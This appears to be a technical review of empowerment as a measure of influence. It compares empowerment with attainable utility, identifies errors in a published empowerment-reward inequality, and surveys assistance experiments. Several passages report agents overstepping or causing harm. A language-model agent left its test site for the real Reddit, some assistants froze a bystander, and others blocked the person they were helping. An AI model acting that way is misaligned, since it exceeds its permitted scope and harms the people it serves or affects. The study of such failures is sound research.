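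Even with a simple interface, a person can influence an outcome without getting what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the device that delivers either of two goals with probability 0.9 and swap its connections, so that someone who pursues one goal gets the other. If the person keeps behaving as before, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about what they wanted, but their chance of getting it falls from 90 per cent to zero. Empowerment and ordinary POWER both assume that the person knows about the swap, in which case they could press the opposite button and succeed as often as before.

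### Width and radius

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) raises a different objection to POWER, which is that a state can have high POWER just because the agent gets high reward there whatever it does, even though the agent isn't steering anything. The paper also objects that POWER requires a goal distribution, which critics such as Thorstad and Tarsney hold responsible for the theorems' conclusions. Empowerment avoids both problems, but the paper finds it unsuitable for measuring what a person has lost, because a loss in bits doesn't measure what the person can still attain by their own standards.

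We can remove the luck by choosing goals that favour no outcome on average. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same Gaussian with mean 0, a state where the agent has no influence scores 0, as it does under empowerment. This distribution is a natural candidate for "broad" rewards, and it allows a direct geometric comparison with empowerment.

The outcome distributions an agent can achieve form a set, and a reward function defines a direction in the space containing that set. Attainable utility is how far the set extends in that direction. When reward functions are drawn from a Gaussian centered at zero, each is as likely as its negative. The attainable utilities of the two add up to the highest expected reward in the set minus the lowest, which is the set's width in that direction. Average attainable utility, which Ji and colleagues call the Gaussian width, is therefore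 half the set's average width. They contrast it with empowerment, which is the set's radius measured by KL divergence.

For the noisy switch at p = 0.25 and the jamming switch at e = 0.5, both sets are line segments. In a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of up, down and jammed, the noisy switch's segment lies in the middle of the side between up and down. The jamming switch's segment is parallel to it and the same length, but halfway towards the jammed corner, so its ends touch the other two sides. With rewards of variance 1, average attainable utility is 0.282 for both switches, because width depends on the segment's length and not on where it lies. Empowerment is 0.189 bits for the noisy switch and 0.5 bits for the jamming switch. The jamming switch has more because one position of the switch is impossible at each end of its segment, and KL divergence gives much more weight to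 ruling an outcome out than to making it somewhat less likely.

Ji and colleagues give a case where the two measures rank two states in opposite orders, even with no jams. From one state, the agent can reliably reach either of two final states. From the other, it can aim for any of three final states but sometimes lands in one it didn't choose. The numbers below are for an agent that, when choosing among three, reaches the state it aims for with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1.

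| Measure | Two reliable choices | Three unreliable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.663 |
| Gaussian rewards | 0.564 | 0.592 |
| Uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Random target, n = 3 | 0.667 | 0.8 |

All three goal distributions favour the third option despite the errors. Empowerment falls because the errors make each outcome weaker evidence of what the agent chose.

Simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that such reversals are common but not typical. The simulations used 50,000 random states, each with eight actions and five outcomes, grouped into environments of 50 states. Within an environment, the average rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with the chance of reaching a random target was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On average, the two measures ranked about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the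 same order.

Broadening the Gaussian rewards doesn't bring the measures closer, because doubling the standard deviation doubles every width and leaves the ranking of states unchanged. Adding rewards for outcomes the agent can't reach also changes nothing, because they never affect its choice. Other distributions can change the ranking. But when a hidden coin takes over half the time, the differences between switches halve in every average over fixed rewards, so their order stays the same. Under empowerment, some switches swap order, so no distribution of fixed rewards, however broad, can turn the average into empowerment.

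## Does raising empowerment provably raise average reward?

No published theorem shows that raising empowerment always raises average reward. The best-known attempt, from 2024, is an inequality that would give a lower bound on average reward, but it fails in simple examples and its proof contains errors. A 2026 theorem does establish a lower bound, under different assumptions. A lower bound is a weaker guarantee, because average reward can stay the same or fall while the bound rises.

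Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that the earlier inequality is, to their knowledge, the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. The objections below come from this report's own calculations, which readers can check by hand.

### An assistant that doesn't know the goal

A robot helping a person usually has to work out what the person is trying to do, and a wrong guess can do harm. Myers and colleagues propose that the robot instead give the person's actions more influence over the future, for example by moving an obstacle out of the way.

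They model the person as Boltzmann-rational. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total discounted reward the person can expect after that action and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If Q is 1 for one of two actions and 0 for the other, the person picks the better one 52.5 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 99.3 per cent at β = 5.

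The robot maximises the person's effective empowerment:

E = expected sum over t of γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state after a random number of further steps, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step. This mutual information depends on how the person and the robot actually behave, whereas ordinary empowerment uses the mix of actions that maximizes it. Myers and colleagues chose this version because an assistant can observe only the person's current behaviour.

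Effective empowerment can be much lower than empowerment. Someone who always presses "up" on a perfectly reliable switch has 1 bit of empowerment but no effective empowerment, because an observer learns nothing from the result. Effective empowerment for a single action can't exceed the entropy of that action. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) uses this limit to train a writing assistant. A language model estimates how predictable the person's next piece of text is, and the assistant learns to write the predictable parts, where the person's own choices would have little influence.

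Effective empowerment also lacks the geometry of ordinary empowerment. Myers and colleagues equate its mutual information with the largest KL divergence between any one action's outcome distribution and the average, but this holds only if the person's mix of actions achieves the channel capacity. Someone who presses "up" on the reliable switch nine times in ten has 0.469 bits of effective empowerment, while the rarer action's outcome distribution diverges from the average by 3.32 bits.

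### What the inequality would guarantee

The theorem averages over goals drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. This divides a total of 1 among the states at random, with every division equally likely. With two states, for instance, the first gets a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and the second gets the rest. A further assumption, called ergodicity, is that some pair of policies can reach every state. Let J be the person's average discounted reward over all these goals. Myers and colleagues claim that for any β above 0, and for γ close enough to 1,

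√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is 2.718. Rearranged, J is at least e · √E/β. If E is 0.01 nats, the floor is 0.27 at β = 1 but only 0.027 at β = 10. It disappears as the person becomes perfectly rational, although a more rational person should collect more reward.

The inequality sets no upper limit on reward, so a person with no empowerment can still do well, just as an agent can leave a hub with eight exits and settle in the one place it wanted. Because it averages over goals, it also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for any particular person. Myers and colleagues note that a family gives up many holiday destinations by having a child, and warn that an assistant shouldn't discourage the family from having one.

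### A fork that breaks the bound

Myers and colleagues state that J lies between 0 and 1. If so, the inequality implies that E can't exceed (β/e)², which is 0.135 nats at β = 1, but E can exceed this limit even with a single choice.

Suppose the person stands at a fork with two exits, each leading to a different state that they can never leave. Every state is reachable from the start, as the printed assumption requires, including the fork itself, because the random number of steps may be zero. The goals favour neither exit, so an observer who doesn't know the goal gives each exit probability 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the choice determines the final state almost completely, and E approaches ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The square root of this limit is 0.83, but the right-hand side of the inequality is at most 0.37 at β = 1. The inequality fails for every β below 2.26.

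The fork also shows which step of the proof fails. Myers and colleagues argue that after a long time the state no longer depends directly on the person's action, so the action carries information about the distant future only through the person's goal. It therefore can't carry more information about the future than about the goal. At the fork with β = 1, the action carries 0.693 nats about the final state but only about 0.02 about the goal, because a person who chooses almost at random has a large effect on what happens without revealing much about what they want.

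### When every step is reversible

The argument about the distant future needs the stronger assumption that the person can always get from any state to any other. But in such a world, a single action has less and less influence as γ approaches 1.

In an environment with two rooms, a person chooses at each step which room to be in next. At γ = 0.99, the future state is on average 99 steps away. The current decision determines that state only if it is exactly one step away, which has a probability of 0.0099, so the action carries only 0.000049 nats of information about it. Summing this over time with discounting multiplies it by 100, so E is 0.0049 nats and its square root is 0.070. Both approach 0 as γ approaches 1.

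Whether the inequality holds here depends on how we read the definition of the rewards. With n states and D(s) for the share of the total that a goal gives to state s, the printed formula is equivalent to

R(s) = (1 − γ) · D(s) − 1/n

Myers and colleagues describe these rewards as having a mean of zero, but the mean is −γ/n. The person therefore loses 1/n at every step, and the total loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With ten states and γ = 0.99, J is at most 1 − 10 = −9. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative, but the left-hand side is a square root, which can't be negative.

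This may only be a misplaced bracket. Multiplying 1/n by 1 − γ as well gives the rewards a mean of zero. Leaving out 1/n keeps total discounted rewards between 0 and 1, as the proof also claims. The table compares all three versions for the two rooms at β = 1.

| γ | √E | (β/e)J, as printed | (β/e)J, zero mean | (β/e)J, no negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.202 | −1.65 | 0.0025 | 0.186 |
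| 0.99 | 0.070 | −18.2 | 0.00030 | 0.184 |
| 0.999 | 0.022 | −184 | 0.000031 | 0.184 |

The inequality holds only if the number in the second column is no larger than the one it is compared with. Both the printed version and the zero-mean version fail throughout, and the zero-mean version fails by more as γ rises. Being in the better room for one step is worth at most 1 − γ, so as γ rises the person has less reason to prefer it, and the average reward shrinks faster than √E. At γ = 0.99, they choose the better room at most 50.25 per cent of the time.

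Without negative rewards, the inequality holds at γ = 0.99 and above, but its lower bound is too low to be useful. Someone locked in one of the rooms would have an average reward of 0.5, because each room is worth that much on average. The lower bound is only 0.19 at γ = 0.99 and 0.06 at γ = 0.999.

### Two further errors in the proof

Effective empowerment is a sum over time. The proof replaces this sum with the information that a sequence of actions carries about one future state, and Myers and colleagues justify the step by the chain rule. The chain rule adds up the information that successive actions carry about the same future state, but each term of effective empowerment concerns a new future state, counted from the time of that action. In the two-room example at γ = 0.99, the sum is 0.0049 nats, while all the person's future actions together carry only 0.0025 nats about one future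 state. The proof needs the sum to be the smaller of these two quantities, but it is about twice as large.

The other error comes where the proof brings in reward. Lemma B.2 states that when a person chooses among k actions with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of the choice is at least ln k − (β/e)². This is correct, but the proof assumes that the worst case is always one good action and the rest bad. With four actions and β = 0.1, one good action lowers the entropy by 0.00097 nats, while two good ones lower it by 0.00125. A standard argument shows that the entropy falls by at most β²/8 for any number of actions, which is a slightly stronger bound than the lemma's.

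Lemma B.3 then claims that the information the person's actions carry about the goal is at most

(β/e)² · (average Q)²

To get this result, Myers and colleagues multiply the limit from Lemma B.2 by the square of the average advantage of the person's choices over random ones. This step doesn't follow from Lemma B.2, because the entropy depends on how far apart the values of the actions are, whereas the average advantage also depends on how often the person picks the better action.

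Suppose there are two actions and two equally likely goals, each of which gives 1 for one action and 0 for the other. At β = 0.1, the person picks the better action with probability 0.525, so the choice carries

ln 2 − H(0.525) = 0.00125 nats

about the goal, with H in nats. The average advantage over a random choice is 0.025, which gives a limit of 0.00000084 nats. The final form of the lemma uses the average Q, 0.525, instead of the advantage. This gives

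(0.1/2.718)² × 0.525² = 0.00037 nats

which is still less than a third of the true value. Dividing a reward of 1 between the two outcomes at random, as the Dirichlet distribution does, doesn't remove the problem. The information is then 0.00042 nats and the limit 0.00035.

The proof also miscounts the number of possible longer action sequences, using K times the number of actions instead of the number of actions raised to the power K + 1. For example, three choices between two actions (K = 2) allow eight sequences, but the formula gives four.

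### Later versions and a later theorem

The submission history of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists three versions, the last from January 2025, and no later correction. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) restates the theorem with the same formula for the rewards and refers to the original paper for the proof of Lemma B.3. It uses the theorem to motivate a hypothesis about language models and then tests that hypothesis by experiment, so its measurements don't depend on the proof.

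Their version of J also includes a bonus for random behaviour. In the two rooms at γ = 0.99 and β = 1, this bonus is about 69, compared with an average reward of 0.5 if no rewards are negative. The bonus is large enough that the inequality would hold even if every goal gave no reward.

Ji and colleagues, who include three of the authors of the 2024 theorem, prove a different result. Their agent has a set of skills, learns its reward function and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The reward of each state is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. If J is the average reward of the chosen skill and I is the mutual information in nats between skills and future states, then

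J ≥ I/(c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

so J is at least about half of I. The theorem covers any set of skills in a world with finitely many states. If the skills are the ones that achieve the capacity, average attainable utility is therefore at least about half the agent's empowerment.

We redid the proof and it holds. The best skill is at least as good as the better of any given skill and the average of all skills. If rewards are Gaussian, the resulting advantage is proportional to the distance between the state distributions of that skill and the average, where each state's squared difference in probability is weighted by the reward variance. A standard inequality relating KL divergence to squared differences then shows that mutual information can be large only if some of these distances are large.

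The large variance keeps the result from depending on how finely we describe the world. If we split every state into two equally likely halves and kept the variance fixed, expected reward would differ less between skills, because the halves' independent rewards would partly cancel. Doubling the variance offsets this exactly. With a variance of 1, we would have to divide the floor by the square root of the number of states.

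Even with the larger variance, the lower bound is well below the actual average reward. The numbers below are for an agent that can reach any of k states with certainty, counting only those states.

| Reachable states (k) | Empowerment (nats) | Floor | Actual J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 1.03 | 4.03 |

In simulations by Ji and colleagues, the lower bound was likewise closest to the actual reward when the agent had strong control over a few outcomes.

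Raising empowerment raises this floor but not necessarily the average reward. The noisy switch at p = 0.25 and the jamming switch at e = 0.5 give the same average reward under Gaussian goals, but their floors are 0.06 and 0.17. Ji and colleagues describe the result as a bound rather than a ranking. If some directions of reward vary less than others, the floor shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance, and it is 0 if that variance is 0.

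### What a result about assistance would need

Ji and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent always picks its best skill, so it doesn't cover a person who makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's inequality for a single decision also assumes a fully rational person.

For one decision by a Boltzmann-rational person, we can replace Lemma B.3 with a correct bound:

information between goal and action ≤ β × average gain over choosing at random

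This holds because β times the gain is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the person's choice probabilities and a uniform choice. Averaged over goals, the divergence from the choice probabilities to the uniform choice is at least the information that the action carries about the goal. In the example with two goals and β = 0.1, β times the average gain is 0.0025 nats, twice that information. The outcome can't carry more information about the goal than the action does, so if the outcome carries any, there must also be some gain.

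This bound replaces effective empowerment with information about what the person wants. At the fork, someone who chooses almost at random has nearly the maximum effective empowerment but gains almost nothing. The bound also requires the person to know what their actions do, and someone using the device with swapped connections doesn't know this.

Extending the result to many decisions would require rewards that still matter to the person as γ approaches 1, unlike those in the two rooms. It would also require a measure of information that counts the same influence only once. To show that an assistant helps by raising empowerment, the theorem would have to compare the person's reward under two different assistants, which a lower bound alone can't do.

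If an assistant only adds to the outcome distributions that a perfectly rational person can achieve, neither the person's empowerment nor their attainable utility can fall, whatever their goal. This guarantee fails for someone who makes mistakes, because mistakes become more likely as the number of options grows. Suppose a person is choosing between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth 0. If an assistant adds three more outcomes worth 0, the person's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2.32 bits, but at β = 1 their chance of choosing the outcome worth 1 falls from 73 to 40 per cent.

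## Do empowerment and success at goals rise together in experiments?

In most experiments, empowerment and success at goals rise together, at least roughly. But the clearest match comes from a maze where every move has a predictable result, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. Studies of assistants and language models replace empowerment with a proxy that is easier to estimate, and their results depend heavily on the proxy. None of these experiments computes both empowerment and average attainable utility exactly in a noisy world, where the two can diverge.

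### A maze with a hundred cells

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues compared empowerment with distance in a 10 × 10 maze. The agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, and its sensor showed which cell it was in. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, so the agent could reach about 23 cells from the worst starting point and 85 from the best.

Klyubin and colleagues also calculated the average shortest path from each cell to all the others. With its sign flipped, this average is the agent's attainable utility when every other cell is equally likely to be the goal and each step has a reward of −1. Cells with more empowerment tended to have shorter average paths, and so higher attainable utility. They call empowerment and average path length "roughly anti-correlated" and show a scatter plot, but give no correlation coefficient.

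Much of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The number of cells within n moves is 2 to the power of the n-step empowerment. A cell at distance d is out of reach at exactly d horizons, from 0 to d − 1 moves. Adding up the unreachable cells at every horizon therefore gives the total distance:

average distance = (1/99) · Σ over n ≥ 0 of (100 − 2^Empₙ)

Ten-step empowerment supplies one term of this sum, and the terms at nearby horizons are similar, so a strong relationship is almost unavoidable. The scatter comes from the remaining horizons. Two starting points can have equally many cells within ten moves while one has more cells next to it. If the agent only had to reach a random cell within ten moves, the rankings of starting points by empowerment and by success would be identical.

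Klyubin and colleagues expected empowerment to stop matching the map of distances if a predator entered the maze. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero, but the map stays the same. This mismatch arises because the map ignores the predator. Attainable utility, like empowerment, falls if something is likely to eat the agent on the way to its target.

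### What a known goal costs

The maze comparison averages over all targets. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani study how much empowerment an agent can keep while it pursues one goal it already knows. They calculate channel capacity as usual, but allow only probability distributions over action sequences whose expected return reaches a chosen minimum.

When an agent has one known goal, succeeding at it more often leaves less room for choice. This can be worked out by hand for a room with four exits, one of which gives a reward of 1. If the agent has to take the rewarded exit at least 25 per cent of the time, its goal-directed empowerment is the full 2 bits. Empowerment falls to 1.79 bits at 50 per cent, 0.63 at 90 per cent and 0 at 100 per cent.

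Catenacci Volpi and Polani accept that staying empowered usually reduces reward. They argue that it is worthwhile when goals change often and unexpectedly, which is the case an average over goals represents. They note that maximising empowerment alone sometimes produces the behaviour that an obvious reward would, such as keeping a pendulum or a bicycle upright. These examples favour a link between empowerment and success, because an agent that loses control of a bicycle also fails at the task.

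### Moving obstacles for someone else

Assistance is a natural test because an assistant often has to act before it knows what a person wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) put a simulated person in a grid with heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The person walked straight towards a goal that the assistant couldn't see. The goal's position varied at random over 100 trials, and the person failed a trial if they hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

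One assistant estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Other assistants tried to infer the person's goal from their movements. These are the results when the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

| Assistant | Success | Average steps, successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
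| Infers it from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from candidates that exclude the true one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises estimated empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance of end positions | 100% | 6.71 |

The assistants that inferred the goal failed when they moved a block on top of it, because the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant avoided this but took longer. If we discount later successes by a factor γ per step, and treat every success as taking the average number of steps, the empowerment assistant does better than the one that considered every cell when γ is above about 0.76. It doesn't beat the assistant that had only two candidates, including the right one, at any discount factor. When the person started in a corner, the assistant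 that considered every cell succeeded 90 per cent of the time, so empowerment had less of an advantage.

Du and colleagues also recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Both versions of the copilot learned from a reward for landing successfully, and one also received a small bonus for the variance of the positions that the lander reached in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the copilot that received the bonus and 17 per cent with the other.

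The bonus made the lander more stable and easier to steer, but when it was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and settled on 0.001. Their result supports adding a small bonus to a task reward, but gives no reason to maximise the bonus alone.

Variance is also a poor substitute for empowerment when outcomes are uncertain, because it ignores whether the agent's actions cause the variation. If someone presses the buttons at random, a reliable switch and an uncontrollable coin have the same variance, although empowerment is 1 bit for the switch and 0 for the coin. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes the noise is weak and has the same strength everywhere.

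### A cooking game where the estimate matters

Myers and colleagues later compared the AvE assistant, which uses the shortcut, with their own assistant, which maximises effective empowerment. They used the same kind of grid with more blocks. With two blocks, both assistants eventually did about equally well. In the harder versions, with up to ten blocks, the AvE assistant did worse than one that acted at random.

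They also used Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and score by preparing dishes. The assistant played with a program that had learned to imitate human players. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
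| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored 21 to 40 per cent higher than the random assistant. AvE scored lower than the random assistant in every layout, although the difference in the coordination ring is within the margin of error. In the cramped room, AvE nearly stopped the cooking. So an assistant meant to increase someone's control can do serious harm if it estimates that control badly.

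It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the estimate, because the two assistants also maximise different quantities. AvE simulates a person who moves at random, while effective empowerment depends on what the person actually does. Overcooked players spend most of their time cooking, so an assistant that gives their actions more influence will probably help them cook. Nobody tells the assistant the player's goal, but the goal shapes the player's behaviour, which affects what the assistant maximises.

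In one episode in the coordination ring, for example, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot, then followed the partner's lead and added another to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full and would have taken less work to finish.

Every player in this experiment had the same goal, a high score, so the results don't measure an average over goals. They also aren't strong evidence against inferring goals, because the reward-inference assistant scored far below random in the cramped room and may have been a weak baseline.

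### Language models with random goals

Song and colleagues came closer to averaging over goals. They compared the effective empowerment of language-model agents with the agents' average discounted reward. In one text game, the agent moved around a grid with boxes to reach a random square. In another, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved disks between three rods to form a random arrangement. They trained the empowerment estimator on records of play, without giving it the goals or rewards.

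In both games, agents with more effective empowerment tended to get higher rewards. When agents were not told to reason step by step, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. When Song and colleagues made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, rewards fell, and so did effective empowerment as a share of the channel capacity.

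Changing the agent, however, didn't change the rules of the game, so empowerment and attainable utility stayed the same, because both assume the best possible play. The comparison between models shows that agents that make better use of their options also earn more. It doesn't show that positions with more empowerment are better for a random goal.

The random goals also affect the estimate, even though the estimator never receives them. An expert that gets a new goal in each game will take different actions from the same position and end up in different places, so its actions carry a lot of information about where it ends up. With only one goal, the expert could succeed in every game and have no effective empowerment.

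Song and colleagues then tested four language models on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of several kinds of website. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward on three of the four sites. With four models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, so these values presumably come from counting repeated runs of the estimator as separate points. They found no clear relationship on the fourth site, a shop, and suggest that its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

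Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. If the 16 points were independent and the two quantities unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about one time in seven.

The choice of reward can even change the sign. The table shows three of the models on WebArena's copy of Reddit, a discussion site.

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
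|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.421 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.710 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.387 |

The o3 model completed the most tasks, but it needed more steps than GPT-4o, so its discounted reward was lower. Among these three models, effective empowerment has a rank correlation of 0.5 with discounted reward and −0.5 with the completion rate. Three models are too few to establish either relationship, but among them the sign of the correlation depends on whether the measure of success takes speed into account.

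The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, had fairly high effective empowerment on this site but performed poorly. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit. It had influence over which pages it saw, but those pages didn't help with its tasks.

Influence and success diverged more on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. On the airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did rewards. On the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, effective empowerment fell as model size increased. The smaller models invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. Because the messages depended on the commands, the estimator measured a lot of influence.

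In another test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Average estimated empowerment was 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The higher estimate for valid details makes sense because logging in opened up more of the site, though it earned no reward itself. But true empowerment can't be negative, so the estimate for invalid details was too low by at least 0.094 bits.

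### Assistants that leave the choices to the user

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tests its assistant on programming. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a text and hands control back once the continuation becomes too unlikely. In one experiment, the language model Gemma took the place of the human programmer on 554 competition problems. On average, Gemma's success rate was nearly three times as high with assistants trained this way as with a baseline trained on the same code without the stopping rule. The training data consisted of Gemma's own attempts at other problems, so the assistants had unusually good information about Gemma's habits.

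In a further experiment with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred the empowerment assistant to an untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other model's, and later deleted fewer characters from what they had accepted. But the empowerment assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person rather than 333, so each person accepted on average about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other model's. People seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less, but the experiment doesn't show that they achieved more.

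The two experiments also used different stopping rules. With the simulated programmer, the assistant learned to stop when the probability of the whole continuation fell below about 80 per cent. With real people, the researchers set the threshold at about 6 per cent after a pilot study.

Stopping at unpredictable text doesn't always leave the person a choice that matters. For example, a variable might be named "total" or "sum" with equal probability. Choosing between them counts as 1 bit of influence over the program's text, but the program runs the same way with either name.

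### When one person's gain is another's loss

An assistant that empowers its user may reduce what other people can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in random 5 × 5 grids with boxes and walls. The user and the bystander each had a goal, which moved to a new random position whenever they reached it. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

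Yang and colleagues then compared the bystander's effective empowerment under the trained assistant and under a random one. The table shows how often it was lower under the trained assistant. Each row covers 100 grids.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
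| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts a loss of any size, so these rates measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much. An assistant whose effect on the bystander was random could score near 50 per cent, so several of the figures are hard to interpret, though the 96 per cent figure is not. Assistants that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the two people were close together.

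Assistants that maximised empowerment did this less, and Yang and colleagues again offer the estimate as an explanation. It was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so the assistant already allowed for the bystander's movements and had less reason to stop them.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user collected significantly less reward, so empowerment and reward moved in opposite directions, though for different people.

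### How much a correlation can show

Even when two measures are almost perfectly correlated, an agent's choice can depend on which one it maximizes. Suppose there are eight rooms, where an agent can reach 2 outcomes with certainty from the first, 3 from the second, and so on up to 9, plus the noisy switch at p = 0.2 and the jamming switch at e = 0.5. Suppose also that every outcome in the example is equally likely to be the target. Empowerment and the average chance of success rank the eight rooms identically and above both switches, but they rank the two switches in opposite orders. The rank correlation across all ten is still 0.988.

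The correlation is high because the number of outcomes varies widely between rooms, and both measures rise with it. The same is true of the maze, where the number of cells within ten moves ranges from about 23 to 85. A correlation across such states mostly shows that more options are better when every outcome is certain. To test whether empowerment also handles uncertainty as average attainable utility does, we would have to compare states with similar numbers of outcomes but different kinds of noise.

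The simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, where the rankings broadly agreed, come closest, but the agent in them makes only a single decision.

### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would be small, such as a grid of 25 cells. Some floors could be icy, so that the agent sometimes slides to a random neighbouring cell, and some doors could jam visibly. With five actions and a horizon of five steps, there are 3,125 possible action sequences. That is few enough for a standard algorithm to calculate the capacity to any precision, so the experiment wouldn't need a proxy.

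Average attainable utility is also easy to calculate at this size. Random targets require one calculation for each possible end state. For uniform or Gaussian rewards, the experimenter could sample reward functions and solve each one until the sampling error is negligible. Testing goals that favour a few cells would show how quickly the agreement between empowerment and average attainable utility disappears when some outcomes matter more than others.

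Both calculations would need to use the same horizon, consider only the final state, and treat feedback in the same way. If the agent can see where it is going when it pursues a goal but must fix its actions in advance when we measure its empowerment, any disagreement between the results might come from that difference.

The experimenter could then rerun the test with a hidden coin flip that sometimes replaces the final state with a random one. The flip can't change how the starting cells rank by average attainable utility, so if it changed how they rank by empowerment, that would be direct evidence that the two measures disagree.

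Finally, an experimenter could compare two assistants that help the same simulated person in this grid. One would maximise the person's exact empowerment, and the other their exact average attainable utility. The person's goals would come from several distributions, including some that the second assistant had not used to compute its average. If the empowerment assistant did worse, a bad estimate of empowerment could not be the reason, whereas it could be in the Overcooked comparison between AvE and the later method.
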